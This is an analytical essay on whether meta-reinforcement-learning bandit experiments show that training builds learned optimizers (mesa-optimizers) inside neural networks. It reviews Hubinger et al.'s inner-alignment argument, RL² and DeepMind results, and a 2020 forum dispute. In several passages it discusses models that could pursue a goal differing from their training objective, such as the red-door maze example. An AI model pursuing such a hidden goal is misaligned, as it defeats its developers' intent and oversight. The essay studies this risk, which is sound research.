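# What toy meta-learning experiments show about learned optimizers in large models

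## What a learned optimizer is and how to weigh evidence for one

Meta-learning means training a system on many related tasks so that it learns each new task faster. In one common small experiment, researchers train a neural network on thousands of short games, each a choice between two slot machines with different odds. They then freeze the network's weights, the adjustable numbers in which training stores its results. Given a new pair of machines, the frozen network tries both and settles on the better one. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, read this as a sign that training can build learning algorithms inside a network, perhaps even optimizers with goals of their own. They suspect that training has done the same in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

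Whether we can conclude anything about a frontier model from the slot-machine experiments depends on what "optimizer" means and on how likely the same result would have been without a learned optimizer.

### Learning with the weights frozen

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Ordinary RL produces a policy for one task, which is a rule that turns observations into actions. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes meta-RL as producing an RL algorithm, which then works out a policy for whatever task it is given.

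*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that most of the later debate concerns. At the start of each round, the experimenters clear the agent's memory and draw a task at random from a task distribution, which is a set of tasks with a probability for each. The agent then plays that task for a fixed number of steps, keeping its memory from step to step. An outer algorithm, such as policy gradient (which makes actions that preceded high reward more likely), changes the weights to raise the total reward across all rounds. For the test, the experimenters freeze the weights and draw new tasks. Any improvement within a test round must therefore come from the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs. If a definite procedure in those activations produces the improvement, that procedure is an inner learning algorithm.

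In ordinary RL, only the training algorithm receives the reward. In meta-RL, the experimenters also feed the last reward and the last action to the network as inputs. They have to, because the tasks differ in what they reward, and Beck and colleagues point out that an agent cannot find a good policy for an unknown task without information about that task's reward. The test also requires a meta-learner to cope with tasks it has not met. Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, class competence at a fixed list of tasks separately, as multi-task learning.

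Language models do something similar, called in-context learning. A model that receives a few solved examples in its prompt often does better on the next problem, although its weights stay the same. The prompt serves the same function as the bandit agent's memory. This similarity is the main reason people connect the two kinds of system.

### Bandits, regret and belief

The slot-machine game is an old problem in statistics called the multi-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the simplest form as its running example. Each arm pays either 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that the player does not know, and the player wants as many payouts as possible. Pulling the arm that has done best so far earns reward now, but pulling another arm may show that it is better.

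Regret measures how well a player handles this trade-off. It is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. If μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(aₜ) the average payoff of the arm chosen at step t, the regret after T steps is

R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)).

Suppose one arm pays 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each pull of the worse arm then adds 0.5 to the regret. A player who chooses at random for 100 pulls will pull the worse arm about 50 times and end with a regret of about 25. If the player learns which arm is better, the regret curve flattens out.

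To learn, the player needs to keep only a partial record of what has happened. A standard method keeps two counts for each arm, one of successes and one of failures. Both start at 1, which represents the assumption that every payoff rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Each pull adds 1 to the chosen arm's success or failure count. The two counts define a Beta distribution, which is a probability curve over the arm's true payoff rate. Its average is the success count divided by the sum of both counts.

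| Event | Arm A (successes, failures) | Arm B (successes, failures) | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A pays | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A fails | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B pays | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B pays | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The four counts in the last row are the player's belief state, which summarises all the information in past observations about which task the player is in. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, so a player who knows only the counts and the number of pulls remaining can do as well as one who has the full history. Beck and colleagues state the general result that the best policy for such a problem depends either on the history or on a sufficient summary of it, such as a probability distribution over the possible tasks. So any agent that plays a bandit well must change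 its behaviour in response to past rewards.

The counts do not yet tell the player what to do. Russo and colleagues give a case with three arms. The first has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A player who always pulls the arm with the best average will stay with the first forever, though the third might well be better. Three standard algorithms avoid this trap:

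- Thompson sampling draws one plausible payoff rate for each arm from its probability curve and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the case above it chooses the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds to each arm's average a bonus that is larger for arms the player has seldom tried, and pulls the arm with the highest sum.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a single score that includes the value of learning more about it, and the player pulls the arm with the highest score.

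Comparisons often use the Gittins index as the upper limit on performance. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) notes that it is the best possible strategy, averaged over the task distribution, when the game has no end and later rewards count for steadily less. Wang and colleagues describe it less precisely, as optimal for games of finite length. Because the optimality result assumes an endless game, an agent can slightly outperform the index in a short game without contradicting that result.

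### What counts as a learned optimizer

Bandit agents became a safety topic because of the term "mesa-optimizer", which comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, is an optimizer because it searches over weights. If it produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". "Learned optimizer" means the same thing here. The base objective guides training, and the mesa-objective is the one the model uses in its own search.

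The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so good results alone do not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search; a person did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would work. Evan Hubinger, the first author, defended this choice in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said people want to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which is hard to do without knowing what an optimizer looks like. Under this definition, however, watching a system from outside can rarely show whether it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one, because networks were hard to interpret and no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed.

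Why expect training to produce such a thing at all? Their main argument is a small model of where the work of optimization gets done. Suppose the environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total of P units of optimization to spend. It can spend some of them, f(x), on building a model that performs x units of search for itself whenever it runs, and the rest on tuning behaviour directly. The tuning has to cover all N situations, whereas the model's own search goes entirely to the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

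(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so search becomes the better choice. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions and say the pull toward search can be weak. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. A two-armed bandit looks closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess, since four counts and a short rule are enough to get close to optimal play. By this argument, it is a poor place to look for search.

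"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two dangers. The first, unintended optimization, is that a system might search hard for extreme ways to satisfy its objective even though its developers never meant to build anything that searches. The second is that the model's objective might differ from the base objective, and the paper calls the task of closing this gap inner alignment. In its example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training, but in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent pursuing the second goal would navigate competently to the wrong place.

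Although Hubinger and colleagues did not think the systems of 2019 contained dangerous mesa-optimizers, they named the two meta-RL papers of 2016 as the existing research that seemed closest to producing them. This brought the bandit agents into the argument.

### Four claims, each stronger than the last

"The network contains a learned optimizer" can express anything from a plain observation to an alarming hypothesis. It helps to separate four claims.

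*Adaptation* means behaviour improves while the weights stay fixed. *Algorithm* means an identifiable learning procedure in the activations produces the improvement. *Search* means the model compares options against an internal objective, as the 2019 definition requires. *Separate goal* means this objective differs from the training reward.

A network can adapt without running a learning algorithm. In a game of three pulls, it could store a move for every possible sequence of outcomes: pull A first, then make one stored move if A gave a reward and another if it didn't, and so on. Seven entries cover the whole game. The network would do better on its third pull than on its first, but nothing inside it would deserve to be called a learning procedure. For 100 pulls, the same table would need more than 10³⁰ entries, which no network can hold, so good play in long games does suggest something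 more compact, though it doesn't show what that is.

A learning algorithm also doesn't have to involve search. "Stay with an arm after a reward, switch after a failure" is a learning rule that is easy to state and test for. When the two arms give rewards 75% and 25% of the time, this rule picks the better arm 75% of the time from the second pull onward. It uses only the last arm and its outcome, and it never compares two options. The boundary isn't sharp, because Thompson sampling ends by taking the higher of two numbers, which could loosely be called a search through two plans. But if search is defined that broadly, the claim that a model has learned to search loses most of what made it worrying.

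An agent can search without having a separate goal. A maze agent might represent several routes in its activations, score each by the reward it expects, and take the best. If its scoring matches the training reward in every maze, including new ones, it is fully a learned optimizer but has no goal of its own. In the red-door case, an agent with only a reflex to walk toward red would fail in the same mazes without searching. Odd behaviour in a new setting is therefore not enough to establish the fourth claim, which presupposes the third.

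### How much a result should change belief

An experiment can be strong evidence for one of these claims and nearly worthless for another. Bayes' rule shows why, and its odds form is the easiest to use. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before.

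The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An exercise in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare shows why the hypothesis's starting probability matters as well as the ratio. A disease affects 0.5% of people, and a test for it misses 2% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. A positive result has a ratio of 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, which is strong evidence. Yet the patient's chance of having the disease rises only to about 9%, because it started at 0.5%.

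With learned optimizers, the problem is more often the ratio itself, because a striking result that was expected either way should change belief very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that large models contain learned optimizers, and then hears that a small frozen network has learned to play bandits. If this result had a probability of 0.99 if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false, the ratio is 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. The odds go from 0.43 to 0.45, and the 30% becomes about 31%. Reaching 90% would take 74 independent results of that strength, and further bandit experiments of the same design would not be independent.

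This was the subject of a dispute in 2020. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post by Adam Scholl, contains notes on an interview with Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist. According to the notes, an inner learning algorithm emerges whenever a system has memory, an RL algorithm trains its weights, and the training data form a sequence of similar tasks. One reader called this evidence that mesa-optimization was "likely and hard to avoid". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the result followed from "extremely basic RL theory". He argued that the best policy for a bandit has to use past rewards, and that RL tends to find policies close to the best one. The outcome was therefore predictable, in his view, and worth "~zero" as evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm. Hubinger agreed that it showed nothing about the internal structure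 of models.

Besides the bandits, Scholl's reply cited an agent that Duan and colleagues had trained to find its way through mazes. Scholl found it hard to imagine how the agent could do so quickly without something one could reasonably call searching. That is a fair reason to look at mazes, where planning ahead helps, but it is still an inference from behaviour. Scholl also asked how Hubinger could dismiss results that the 2019 paper had described as the closest to mesa-optimization. Hubinger's dismissal is compatible with that description, since research can come closest to producing mesa-optimizers without having produced one. Botvinick's group had inspected a trained network and, according to Scholl's notes, found units that seemed to encode the expected value of options, based on past experience. That is some evidence for a learning algorithm, but a network can keep such estimates without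 searching over plans.

Shah's objection has a limit, because the *Bayes' Theorem* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a likelihood relative to background information, and readers differ in what they know. Someone who had never worked out what good bandit play requires could reasonably learn something from the experiment. The reader who had been impressed said much the same after reading Shah, and became less sure. But such a reader is learning what theory already implied about adaptation. The bandit result demonstrates adaptation directly, so it is about as good as evidence gets for that first claim, but its likelihood ratio for search is close to 1.

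A better test is one that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers inspect a network's internals and find that it scores several candidate plans before it acts. They would expect to see this with probability 0.6 if the network searches and 0.1 if it does not. The ratio is 6, so a 30% credence that it searches rises to 72%. That figure applies to the network they inspected, and anyone who doubts that small networks resemble large ones has to discount it before applying it to a frontier model.

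## Bandit agents that keep learning with frozen weights

In 2016, a group at Berkeley and OpenAI and another at DeepMind trained bandit agents of this kind. Both used a recurrent network, which has a memory because it passes some of its activations from each step to the next. Their experiments measure how well the agents play and, in a few places, narrow down what sort of rule they follow. In 2020, the DeepMind work started an argument about whether any of this was evidence for learned optimizers.

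### How close to optimal

Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, drew every arm's payoff rate at random between 0 and 1. Their outer algorithm was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the policy. After training, they compared the agent, which they named RL², with standard algorithms on 1,000 bandits of each size. The comparison was demanding because they tuned the adjustable algorithms separately for each size and gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins method the distribution the payoff rates came from. Exact Gittins indices are hard to compute, so they used the best of several approximations.

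The table gives the average total reward in six of their nine settings. "Greedy" always pulls the arm with the best record so far.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB | Gittins (approx.) | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
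| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

We learn very little about the agent from the ten-pull games, because the greedy rule does almost as well as anything else. But with 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² scores more than six points above greedy play and slightly above the Gittins approximation, so it must be doing something better than always pulling the arm that looks best so far.

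RL² falls behind the Gittins player in the largest game, and comparing their total rewards understates the gap. The best of k random arms pays k/(k+1) of the time on average, or about 98% for 50 arms, so a player who knew the best arm from the start would collect about 490. Relative to that total, the Gittins player has a regret of about 27 and RL² has a regret of about 51, nearly twice as much.

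Either the network was too limited to represent better play, or TRPO had failed to find the right weights. Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture in a different way to find out which explanation was right.

When the network was trained to predict the Gittins method's choice at every step of recorded games that the method had played, it did as well as the method on new bandits. So weights for near-optimal play existed, but the outer algorithm had not found them.

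The network trained by imitation adapts to new bandits with frozen weights, just as RL² does, but it learned its strategy from examples the researchers supplied rather than from reward. Watching only the finished agent play therefore can't reveal whether a learning procedure emerged without being specified or was taught directly. It also can't reveal whether the network computes anything like a Gittins index, since a simpler rule might lead to nearly the same choices.

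RL² also outperformed standard methods in short runs but not in long ones when tested on random Markov decision processes, small artificial worlds in which an action also changes the agent's situation. Each world had ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes in a new world, RL² collected an average total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of six standard methods. Over 100 episodes, it collected 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best standard method. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² did better in the short runs because it started exploiting sooner, when there was too little data to estimate the world well, and that the outer training problem became harder as the number of episodes grew.

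### What the DeepMind agents assumed about their arms

Wang and colleagues used a small network of 48 LSTM units, a type of recurrent cell that can hold information over many steps. They trained it for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each and tested it on 300 new episodes. They tried 100 random settings of the outer algorithm, picked the five that did best on half of the test episodes, and plotted the average of those five on the other half. Splitting the episodes guards against favoring settings that were just lucky, but the plots still only show how well the method does with its best settings, not how often it works.

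For one harder task, the same paper does report how often runs succeeded. The agent saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always gave a reward, and had to turn toward that one. Under the best settings, 26% of runs with a single LSTM and 43% of runs with two stacked LSTMs reached top performance. Most runs fell short even with those settings, which matters for the claim that learning algorithms are hard to avoid.

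In the basic experiment, the two arms had independent reward rates. The agents finished with less regret than Thompson sampling or UCB but more than the Gittins method. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. This control confirms that the agent improves by using reward information, but the result was almost guaranteed. If both arms' rates come from the same distribution, a player who never learns the result of a pull will win half the time on average whatever it does, so better performance would have suggested a bug.

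A second set of agents trained on two linked arms whose payoff rates always added up to 100%. The rates were 90% and 10% in the easy version, 75% and 25% in the medium version, and 60% and 40% in the hard version. A fourth version drew the first arm's rate uniformly between 0% and 100%.

Linked arms make the problem much simpler, as a short calculation shows. A win on A and a loss on B are now equally good evidence for A. Let d be the number of results that favour A minus the number that favour B. In the medium version, each result in A's favour triples the odds that A is the better arm, because 0.75/0.25 = 3, so after any history the odds are

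odds that A is better = 3ᵈ.

The best move is to pull A when d is positive and B when d is negative. Both arms give the same information, so the agent never needs to pull the worse-looking arm just to explore. The 3 becomes 9 in the easy version and 1.5 in the hard version, but the rule stays the same. The rule is also optimal in the uniform version, so an agent can play all four versions optimally by keeping one counter and comparing it with zero.

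Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on easy or medium bandits also did well on the uniform version, and did about as well on hard bandits as agents trained on those. They took this as some generalization beyond the training distribution, which it is, but any agent that had found the counter rule would transfer in the same way. Agents trained on hard bandits were the exception, doing relatively poorly on the other linked versions. This result is more informative about what the networks learned. A network running the exact rule would have handled those versions without loss, so these agents had evidently learned something rougher.

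All the agents trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent arms. The counter rule explains why. Suppose A gives a reward 90% of the time and B 60%, and the agent happens to start with B. It wins more often than it loses, counts every win as evidence against A, and may never try A again. An agent running a general bandit algorithm such as UCB would not make this mistake, whatever bandits it had played before. So this control shows that the networks learned a procedure for a particular family of bandits rather than a general algorithm, a possibility that removing the reward did not rule out.

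### Paying for information and tracking change

The agent's behavior in the next experiment looks most like foresight. The agent had eleven arms and only five pulls. Nine arms always paid 1, and one target arm paid 5. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. For example, a payout of 0.2 meant that the second arm was the target. On the first pull, the informative arm paid 0.55 on average, while any other arm paid 1.4 on average.

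Pulling the informative arm first and then the target four times earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other arms one by one until the target turns up earns only about 11. The trained agent found the better strategy, but Thompson sampling could not, because it pulls whichever arm would pay the most if its guess about the target were right, and that is never the informative arm.

The agent's behavior is very weak evidence that it searches, weighing a present loss against a future gain, because a network that had stored a fixed rule would behave identically here. The informative arm was in the same position in every episode, and the researchers gave each possible payout its own input line to make learning easier. "Pull the eleventh arm, then pull the arm that the payout indicates" is a rule with eleven entries. The outer algorithm could have settled the trade-off during training, leaving the network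 to store only that rule.

In the last bandit experiment, the payoff rates changed during an episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent did not know which kind of episode it was in. The usual yardstick for such tasks is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which keeps an estimate V of an arm's value and moves it part of the way toward each new reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how quickly old results lose their influence on the estimate. At α = 0.5, the latest reward makes up half of the estimate, the one before it a quarter, and so on. A higher rate works better when the world changes faster. Wang and colleagues found that 0.5 was the best single value across their episodes, and their agent had less regret than a player using that value.

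They then fitted the rule to the agent's choices in blocks of ten episodes. A model with a separate learning rate for each block described the choices better than a model with one rate throughout, and the fitted rates were higher in the volatile blocks. As a check, they fitted the same models to a player that used a fixed rate, and letting the rate vary did not improve the fit. The fit to the agent's choices also improved when they allowed for occasional choices that the estimated values did not explain, which suggests that the network was not running exactly this rule.

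The learning rate here describes the agent's behaviour, and nobody had measured it inside the network. This is still the best evidence for the algorithm claim among the 2016 bandit results. An agent with one fixed update rule would have failed the test, and so would one that repeated whichever arm had just been rewarded. To pass, an agent needed a memory that reflected how quickly the environment was changing as well as which arm was better.

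### The dispute of August 2020

In 2018 Wang, Botvinick and others at DeepMind used agents like these as a model of the brain. They proposed that the dopamine system acts as an outer RL algorithm that trains the prefrontal cortex, a region associated with planning, to run a second RL algorithm in its activity. As part of their evidence, they showed that trained networks reproduced findings from experiments on monkeys and people. For instance, the network raised its learning rate when a bandit became volatile, as people do.

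In a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI alignment takes place, Adam Scholl called this work a "relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and took it as tentative evidence that training readily produces such systems. He was most struck that Botvinick's group at DeepMind had not set out to create a second learner. They may have found the effect by accident, but Duan and colleagues built nearly the same set-up on purpose to obtain a learned algorithm. Duan's group chose to feed in past rewards, preserve the memory between episodes and draw a new task for each round.

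Rohin Shah objected that basic RL theory already predicted the result, because the bandit task is partially observable. The payoff rates are hidden from the agent, and past rewards are its only clue to them, so an agent that has learned to play well will respond to rewards whether or not its weights are frozen.

Shah compared the agent to a network that plays Pong. Nobody calls it learning when that network uses the ball's position to decide how to move the paddle. The bandit agent uses its rewards in the same way, and Shah thinks people call this learning mainly because bandit researchers call their strategies learning algorithms.

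The claim that a good policy must use past rewards is close to a theorem, and the table above shows how much using them helps. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, a policy that ignores its history averages about 50, while RL² scored 83.5. The claim that RL will find such a policy is an empirical generalization, and Shah qualified it when a commenter challenged him. He said that deep RL isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, that it often needs heavy tuning, and that researchers tend to publish the runs that worked. He added that someone who had expected RL to fail on bandits could reasonably revise that view after seeing it succeed. The shortfall in the 50-arm game fits his caveats, since TRPO found a good policy but missed a better one that the network could represent.

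Evan Hubinger reached a similar conclusion from the order of events. The outer algorithm can use a reward only after the agent has acted and received it, so if the next choice depends on working something out from the results so far, the model has to do that itself. Another commenter replied that the outer algorithm could in principle update the weights after every pull, and that a recurrent agent would probably still learn to explore. On that view, the agent adapts through its activations because they record a handful of wins and losses more conveniently than small weight changes do. Both explanations give a reason to expect adaptation, but not search.

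Scholl asked why experienced researchers had presented the result as a discovery if it was so predictable. Shah admitted that he did not know, and he counted this as evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to people in the field. He noted that the OpenAI paper did not present its results as surprising and that the DeepMind paper addressed neuroscientists.

Scholl also quoted a passage describing the network's dynamics as a full RL algorithm, distinct from the one that trained it, and pointed to an experiment designed to distinguish planning from habit. He credited both to the OpenAI paper, but both come from Wang and colleagues. The error matters a little because his account suggested that two groups had tested for planning, when only one had. That experiment, the two-step task, supports his position better than any bandit task does. Shah, who said in a parallel thread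 that he had only skimmed the 2018 paper, described it as a study of bandits and did not discuss the two-step task.

His general reply was that a paper reporting only good behaviour cannot be evidence for search, since the network might have memorized what good behaviour is. Taken literally, this is too strong, because behaviour can be evidence for one internal procedure over another when the two would act differently. For example, the agent's behaviour on the volatile bandit was evidence against a fixed learning rate. The reply does hold for the ordinary bandits, because an agent would play them the same way whether or not it searched.

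Scholl had another argument, which did not depend on bandits. If dopamine trains a learner in the prefrontal cortex, and if people search through options when they think, then an RL system has already produced a learned optimizer in the only generally intelligent case available for study. Shah's objection does not apply to this argument. However, the argument relies on an unproved theory of the brain and assumes that what holds for a brain will hold for a larger network. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of part of the 2019 paper, gives a related example of a task that seems to have benefited from mesa-optimization, human survival on the savanna. The outer optimizer in that example is evolution, while Scholl's claim concerns a second layer of training, within one person's lifetime.

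Some of the disagreement was about words. Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist" because so many processes looked like search to him. Shah replied that under such a broad definition, any generally intelligent policy counts as a mesa-optimizer, since intelligence includes learning quickly. The probability that advanced RL systems will be mesa-optimizers is then already close to 1, so experiments can't raise it much. Shah did not object to saying that the networks learned a learning algorithm. The two men therefore largely agreed that the networks adapt and, in a loose sense, that they learned an algorithm. They disagreed about whether the networks search, and the bandit results support Shah's view on that question.

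Hubinger also agreed with Shah about search, and said he had made the same point privately before Shah commented. He thought RL² was a better example of something close to mesa-optimization than the 2018 work was.

### Heuristics or Bayesian inference

In a separate exchange about the algorithm claim in the same thread, Nevan Wichers suggested that the agent in the picture-choosing task might follow a crude heuristic: nine times out of ten, pick whatever gave the best rewards over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Such an agent would not be a mesa-optimizer, because it never scores possible actions against a goal.

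Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that researchers in the field usually argue for something richer than tracking the current winner, which would need only one neuron. They call it amortized Bayesian inference. Exact Bayesian inference would use the results so far to calculate the probability of each possible task after every pull. An amortized version does most of the computation in advance, during training, which shapes the network so that its activations move directly to a summary of the evidence, much like a bandit player's counts of successes and failures. A simple decision rule can then act on that summary.

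The behavioural results favour Gwern's account over the heuristic Wichers proposed. Duan and colleagues tested a similar rule, which usually pulls the best-looking arm and otherwise pulls a random one, and they tuned how often it explored. It scored 77.4 against 83.5 for RL² with 10 arms and 100 pulls, and 413.6 against 438.9 with 50 arms and 500 pulls. A fixed ten-step window would also fail to adjust to volatility. These agents and tasks differ from those Wichers discussed, but the agents were produced by the same method. Botvinick and Wang have since taken part in a psychology research programme, set out in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, that builds on the finding that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms.

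However, Gwern's reply does not refute Wichers's conclusion. An agent that keeps a good summary of the evidence and applies a simple rule to it has a learning algorithm but does no search. If anything, the Bayesian account makes search less necessary, because training has already determined what to do with each summary. Direct support for that account has to come from the networks' internal states.

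### Search, control and knowing the task already

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, at first treated Scholl's post as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common. After Shah's comments, he considered it only weak evidence and admitted that he had not read the paper closely enough to know it was about something as modest as bandits. He still came away more worried about inner alignment because of the thinking he had done on the subject, which he organized around two distinctions.

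The first comes from Demski's earlier post *Selection vs Control*. A selection process examines many candidates, scores them and keeps the best, as a chess program does with moves. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, acts once in the world and corrects its course as it goes. Its objective need not be represented inside it, so an observer may have to infer one. Demski pointed out that the 2019 definition of an optimizer includes selection but not control, and he did not want to reserve the word for either. A learned selection process is a mesa-searcher, and a learned control process is a mesa-controller. By these definitions, a bandit agent that updates a few counts and follows a rule is a mesa-controller.

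Whether mesa-controllers are dangerous is harder to settle. Demski granted that they sound less dangerous because they do not plan strategically with a model of the world, but he thought that a network containing an RL algorithm could adapt to new situations and produce clever behaviour not seen in training. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, one participant argued that gradient descent favours programs resembling a thermostat over programs resembling step-by-step tree search. The participant accepted that a network could run a few steps of gradient descent internally, but would not call it very search-like, because those steps would account for only a tiny part of the optimization. The participant also said that search and control are not fundamentally different at high levels of capability. If that is right, a bandit agent's lack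 of search is less reassuring than it looks, though the agent is still no evidence that stronger systems search.

Demski's second distinction is between learning a task and locating it, which means recognizing which of many familiar tasks one is facing. He illustrated it with a network that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the network can store this as a fixed rule. If a rainy day makes another rainy day more likely, showing the network one rainy day improves its forecasts, which looks like learning from a single example. If longer rainy spells are also more likely to continue, its forecasts improve with each further day of rain. And if all these patterns drift over time, a network that predicts well begins to look like a general learner. A second learning algorithm doesn't clearly appear at any of these steps. Demski applied the same idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020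 large language model. When examples in a prompt help it with arithmetic, it may be recognizing that the text contains arithmetic, a task it can already do.

The difference matters for safety because an agent that learns new tasks can acquire abilities its developers did not expect, while one that only locates tasks stays close to what it encountered in training. Vaniver, who also commented on Scholl's post, made the same distinction and wrote that the bandit agents were clearly only locating tasks. Demski wrote that he had no idea which they were doing.

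The 2016 experiments contain some evidence on this point that neither of them cited. Wang and colleagues took agents trained on linked arms and tested them on independent ones. This was a small change, since there were still two levers and rewards of 0 and 1. An agent that could learn unfamiliar bandits should have learned that a win on one arm was no longer evidence against the other. But on independent arms, these agents did worse than agents trained on independent arms, as one would expect if they were still inferring which of the bandits from their training they faced.

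## What was found inside the bandit agents

Researchers could not tell from the 2016 agents' play whether the agents kept anything like a player's counts of wins and losses. They have since worked out what information a perfectly trained agent would have to remember, and have looked for it in the activations of real networks.

### Why full training should produce Bayesian play

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) begins with prediction, which is simpler than choosing arms. Suppose a trainer picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then tosses it several times. Before each toss, a network outputs a probability of heads. Each round uses a new coin, and the network is not given that coin's chance of heads.

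The Bayesian prediction equals the frequency in the training data. For example, three-quarters of the rounds that open with two heads continue with a third, because coins that favour heads produce more such openings, and Bayes' rule also gives 3/4. The network's penalty on each toss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and the average penalty is lowest when its predictions equal the frequencies in the data. So a network that has reached the minimum predicts as a Bayesian would. It must hold in memory whatever it uses from earlier tosses. As with a bandit arm, two counts are enough, because the right prediction after h heads and t tails is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

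Such a network need not apply Bayes' rule at any point. It performs the amortized inference that Gwern Branwen described in the 2020 thread.

In a bandit, reward takes the place of the penalty. An agent that has maximized average reward over the task distribution is Bayes-optimal by definition. Rohin Shah raised a less exact version of this point a year later, objecting that theory already predicts adaptation. Ortega and colleagues also describe training the network to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task, which produces a Thompson sampler instead.

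The argument holds only if the network can represent the solution, its memory is large enough and starts each round in the same state, and training covers enough tasks and reaches the minimum. Ortega and colleagues call the last condition "a very strong assumption", and it was not met in the 50-arm game of 2016.

Even a network that meets every condition may store heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads as different states. Both call for the same prediction, but nothing in training forces the network to merge them. Ortega and colleagues trained a 20-cell LSTM on rounds of ten tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The plot did look much like a grid of counts, but this was only one network on a very easy task.

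They add that meta-learning doesn't require anyone to divide the data into tasks. A network with finitely many memory states that reads one endless stream must return to some state again and again, and each stretch between returns serves as a fresh task. Training on the stream can therefore amount to meta-learning, and whoever trains the network has little control over what it learns to learn. The proof establishes that this can happen, but not how often it does.

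### Mapping one agent's memory onto another's

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks of 20 steps each. Ten were prediction tasks with coins, three-sided dice and numbers drawn from standard probability distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, two that paid 1 or 0 and two that paid varying amounts. They trained ten LSTM networks per task, with memories that held 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits.

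These tasks were chosen because the best possible agent can be computed for comparison. The optimum is exact for prediction, but the comparison agent for the bandits used the Gittins index, which is only approximately optimal in short games. Over 500 episodes, the trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents. The ten networks for each task differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. So on tasks this small, training comes close to the minimum that the theory assumes.

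Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal workings by treating each agent as a state machine, which has a current state, a rule for updating that state after each input, and a rule for producing an output. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be matched to a state of the first so that the match still holds after any input and matched states give the same outputs. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

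The coin example shows how simulation can work in only one direction. Suppose a network stores heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads as two different states. A map from the network to the optimal agent can send both to "one head, one tail". The reverse map would have to send "one head, one tail" to both of the network's states, but a map can send each input to only one output.

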